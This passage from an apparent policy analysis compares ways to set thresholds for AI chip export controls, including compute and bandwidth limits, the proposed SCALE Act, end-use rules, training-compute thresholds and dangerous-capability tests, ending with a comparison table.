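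Workload scores come closest to measuring what a buyer will do with a chip, but they are hard to use as a legal limit. Companies enter MLPerf to get high scores, but a company that needed a low score to export its chip would have no reason to tune its software. An update after the sale could then make the same chip much faster. Officials would have to judge whether a company had tried to score well.

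They could avoid this by using the roofline model to calculate the highest speed a chip could reach on each workload, since bad software can't lower that figure. Peak compute sets that speed for most training, and memory bandwidth sets it for small-batch text generation. Limiting the two calculated speeds would therefore be equivalent to restricting any chip that exceeds a limit on either peak compute or memory bandwidth, a rule exporters could apply without a laboratory.

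Adding details of a chip's design can improve predictions of its performance. Ning and Wentzlaff found that combining peak compute with architectural limits narrowed the spread of possible performance on a workload by a factor of up to 42.4. This suggests that peak compute alone leaves out information that officials could get from the design.

### Limits on total computing power

A limit on each chip doesn't limit how many chips a buyer can get. The House Select Committee on China (2025) warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that existing controls don't protect America's relative advantage in computing power.

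The January 2026 rule permits large exports even with a cap of half of US sales. McGuire estimates that NVIDIA could sell China about 1 million H200s, and the think tank CNAS (2026) puts the limit at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. According to McGuire, a million H200s would increase the computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250% over what Chinese chips alone would provide, which implies that Chinese chips would supply the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s. CNAS similarly says that the permitted exports are more than twice the expected output of Chinese factories.

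A limit on total computing power is the best way to restrict how much AI work a country or company can do, and it spares small buyers such as universities. But officials would have to know who holds or rents every large group of chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how the January 2025 rule moved in this direction by setting conditions on how many chips buyers could import, where they could use them and how they had to secure them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls alone don't enable officials to detect chips diverted through third countries or stop buyers from combining many weaker chips.

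Rented computing power is easier to count because cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for these companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a limit. This would fix a weakness of the November 2026 rule, which lets a company use the same chips for longer without crossing the threshold. However, a customer can split its work among several cloud companies, and billing records don't cover chips that a company owns and runs itself.

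### A limit relative to the buyer's own chips

The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would tie the limit to what China can make. The Commerce Department would refuse licences for AI hardware with more than 110% of the performance of the most capable Chinese-made equivalent. A Chinese product would count only if it were in steady production at a volume that could meet at least 25% of annual demand from China and the other countries covered. If no product met that condition, the department would refuse every application.

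The SCALE Act's limit on chip exports to China would rise as Chinese chips improved, so it would go out of date more slowly than a fixed number. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) argues that under the bill, American companies could keep competing for Chinese customers without helping them make breakthroughs they couldn't achieve alone. The bill also aims to crowd Chinese chipmakers out of their own market.

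The bill requires officials to measure processing power, interconnect bandwidth and "memory capacity bandwidth". The last term is unclear, because capacity is how much data a memory holds and bandwidth is how fast the data moves. The committee's summary mentions only capacity. The bill also doesn't specify how to combine the measures, so if one Chinese chip has more compute and another has faster memory, neither is clearly the "most capable".

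Whether regulators set separate limits or use a composite could decide which American chips are legal to sell. According to AI Frontiers, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. If the 910C were the reference chip, the limits would be roughly 13,200 TPP and 3,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 would exceed both. The H20 has less than a fifth of the permitted TPP, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second is over the limit. Officials would have to refuse the H20 if each measure had its own limit, but they could allow it under a composite that gave enough weight to TPP.

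NVIDIA's best chips would be far above the limit under any reasonable combination. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate that they are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

The production test could also produce odd results. Suppose Chinese companies made five different chips and each met 20% of demand. China would then be self-sufficient, but no single chip would reach 25%, so officials would have to refuse all exports. If the companies concentrated production on one model, the limit would rise even if Chinese technology had not improved.

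A separate cap on total AI hardware might matter more than the 110% limit. Officials would by default refuse an export that took the total available to the covered countries above 5% of the US total. If Chinese factories add the equivalent of 400,000 H200s in 2026, that output alone would be 5% of a US stock of 8 million. Chinese companies also already own or rent other chips, so the cap could block most exports, even of chips that met the 110% limit.

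The bill has made little progress since John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, introduced it on 15 April 2026. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors, and PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in August. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a plan to add three other measures, the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts, to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved the addition of three export-control bills, led by the AI Overwatch Act.

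### Limits on use

A rule can also prohibit particular uses, such as military work, regardless of a chip's performance. This addresses the government's concern directly, leaves other uses unrestricted and doesn't become outdated when chips get faster. But it is hard to enforce, because a buyer can switch a chip from one program to another at any time.

The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that their chips won't go to military or intelligence users. McGuire notes that the most likely buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which have documented ties to China's military and security services, and that US officials have few ways to prove a certification false. CNAS calls the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable.

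Monitoring works better when a cooperative company runs the data centre, so limits on use are more practical for rented chips than for chips the buyer already has. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and recognising a training run doesn't show what the model is for.

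### Training compute and tests of finished models

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold to the model. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, defends training compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. It adds that the rules spare academics and small companies because large training runs cost so much.

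Pistillo and colleagues also describe the limits of a training-compute threshold. Specialised biological models can be dangerous even when trained with little compute, and a developer might combine several models that are each below the threshold. Ansari adds that the EU has no independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models doubles about every six months, which is a tenfold increase in 20 months. Raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, as some researchers propose, would therefore offset less than two years of growth. Another proposal is to adjust compute for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues point out that this adjustment requires a performance measure that can compare models from different years, so it depends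 on the same disputed scales as the ECI.

Officials can use training compute to work out a limit on hardware, but it can't be the legal trigger for a chip export control because the buyer hasn't trained the model yet. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, a developer would need about 2,900 H100s, or roughly 46 million TPP, to perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. BIS's limit on remote access is about a quarter of that.

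Tests of particular dangerous abilities are the most direct measure of what governments fear. Kimi K3 scored well on a general index but did far worse than its American rivals when the US and UK governments tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A rule on exports of finished models could require a licence for any model that reached a set level on any one of several such tests, which the exporter could run before release.

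The rule would have to specify the tools, the time allowed, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Suppose the legal limit is a 50% success rate and a model succeeds on three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the result doesn't show whether the model is below the limit. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval is about 21% to 40%, which is entirely below the limit. Developers who want a low result have a reason not to get the best performance from their models, so independent testers would have to run or check the tests.

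A model can also improve after the test through further training, and a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. For chip exports, the tests are more useful for revising the hardware limits. If a model crosses a threshold for dangerous capability, officials can find out how much computing power its developer used and adjust the limits accordingly.

### Simple limits and the designs they invite

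In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still workable. They say that smuggling replaced legal circumvention after the October 2023 chip rule, which they take as a sign that the rule covered the right chips. They also expect the developers with the most computing power to stay ahead as algorithms improve, and to use their stronger models to build defences.

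A rough measure that everyone can calculate may also work better in practice than an accurate one that few people can apply. Exporters have to decide whether each order needs a licence, and officials have to be able to check the decision. If the answer depends on a laboratory test or a judgement about the buyer's plans, companies will reach different answers about the same chip.

But Aarne and Petrie's example is weaker than they suggest, because NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit the October 2023 limits. CSET lists five other chips that NVIDIA cut down for China, and Chinese versions of three Intel products. Ning and Wentzlaff searched for the best designs the rules allowed and found one that was 27% faster than a restricted chip at generating text and 4% faster at reading prompts. When a threshold is published, designers know exactly what they have to reduce and can improve everything else.

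Whether such a chip defeats a rule depends on the rule's purpose. The H20 is largely consistent with the aim of a rule meant to slow conventional training, but it defeats a rule also meant to limit text generation. Before publishing a limit, officials could look for the most useful chip the draft would permit, as Ning and Wentzlaff did.

The AI Overwatch Act would deal with near-threshold designs more bluntly, by requiring officials to refuse licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that approaches the performance limits, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). This would remove the incentive to design chips just below those limits. But if officials define "approaches" precisely, they create a second, lower limit for designers to aim at, and if they don't, exporters can't be sure which chips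 they can legally export.

Regular updates help a threshold keep up with both new designs and faster chips. Gupta and Reddie recommend revising the figures every two years and reconsidering the choice of measures every five. Pistillo and colleagues cite a study that found US agencies are more likely to review a rule when they have a clear interval for doing so.

For a chip export rule meant to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, the options compare roughly as follows.

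| What the rule limits | Tracks the worrying use | Easy to check before shipment | Hard to design around | Spares harmless goods | Ages slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One composite number | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Several specifications, "and" | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Several specifications, "or" | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Workload scores | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
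| Total computing power | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| 110% of the buyer's own chips | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| End use | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |
| Training compute | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
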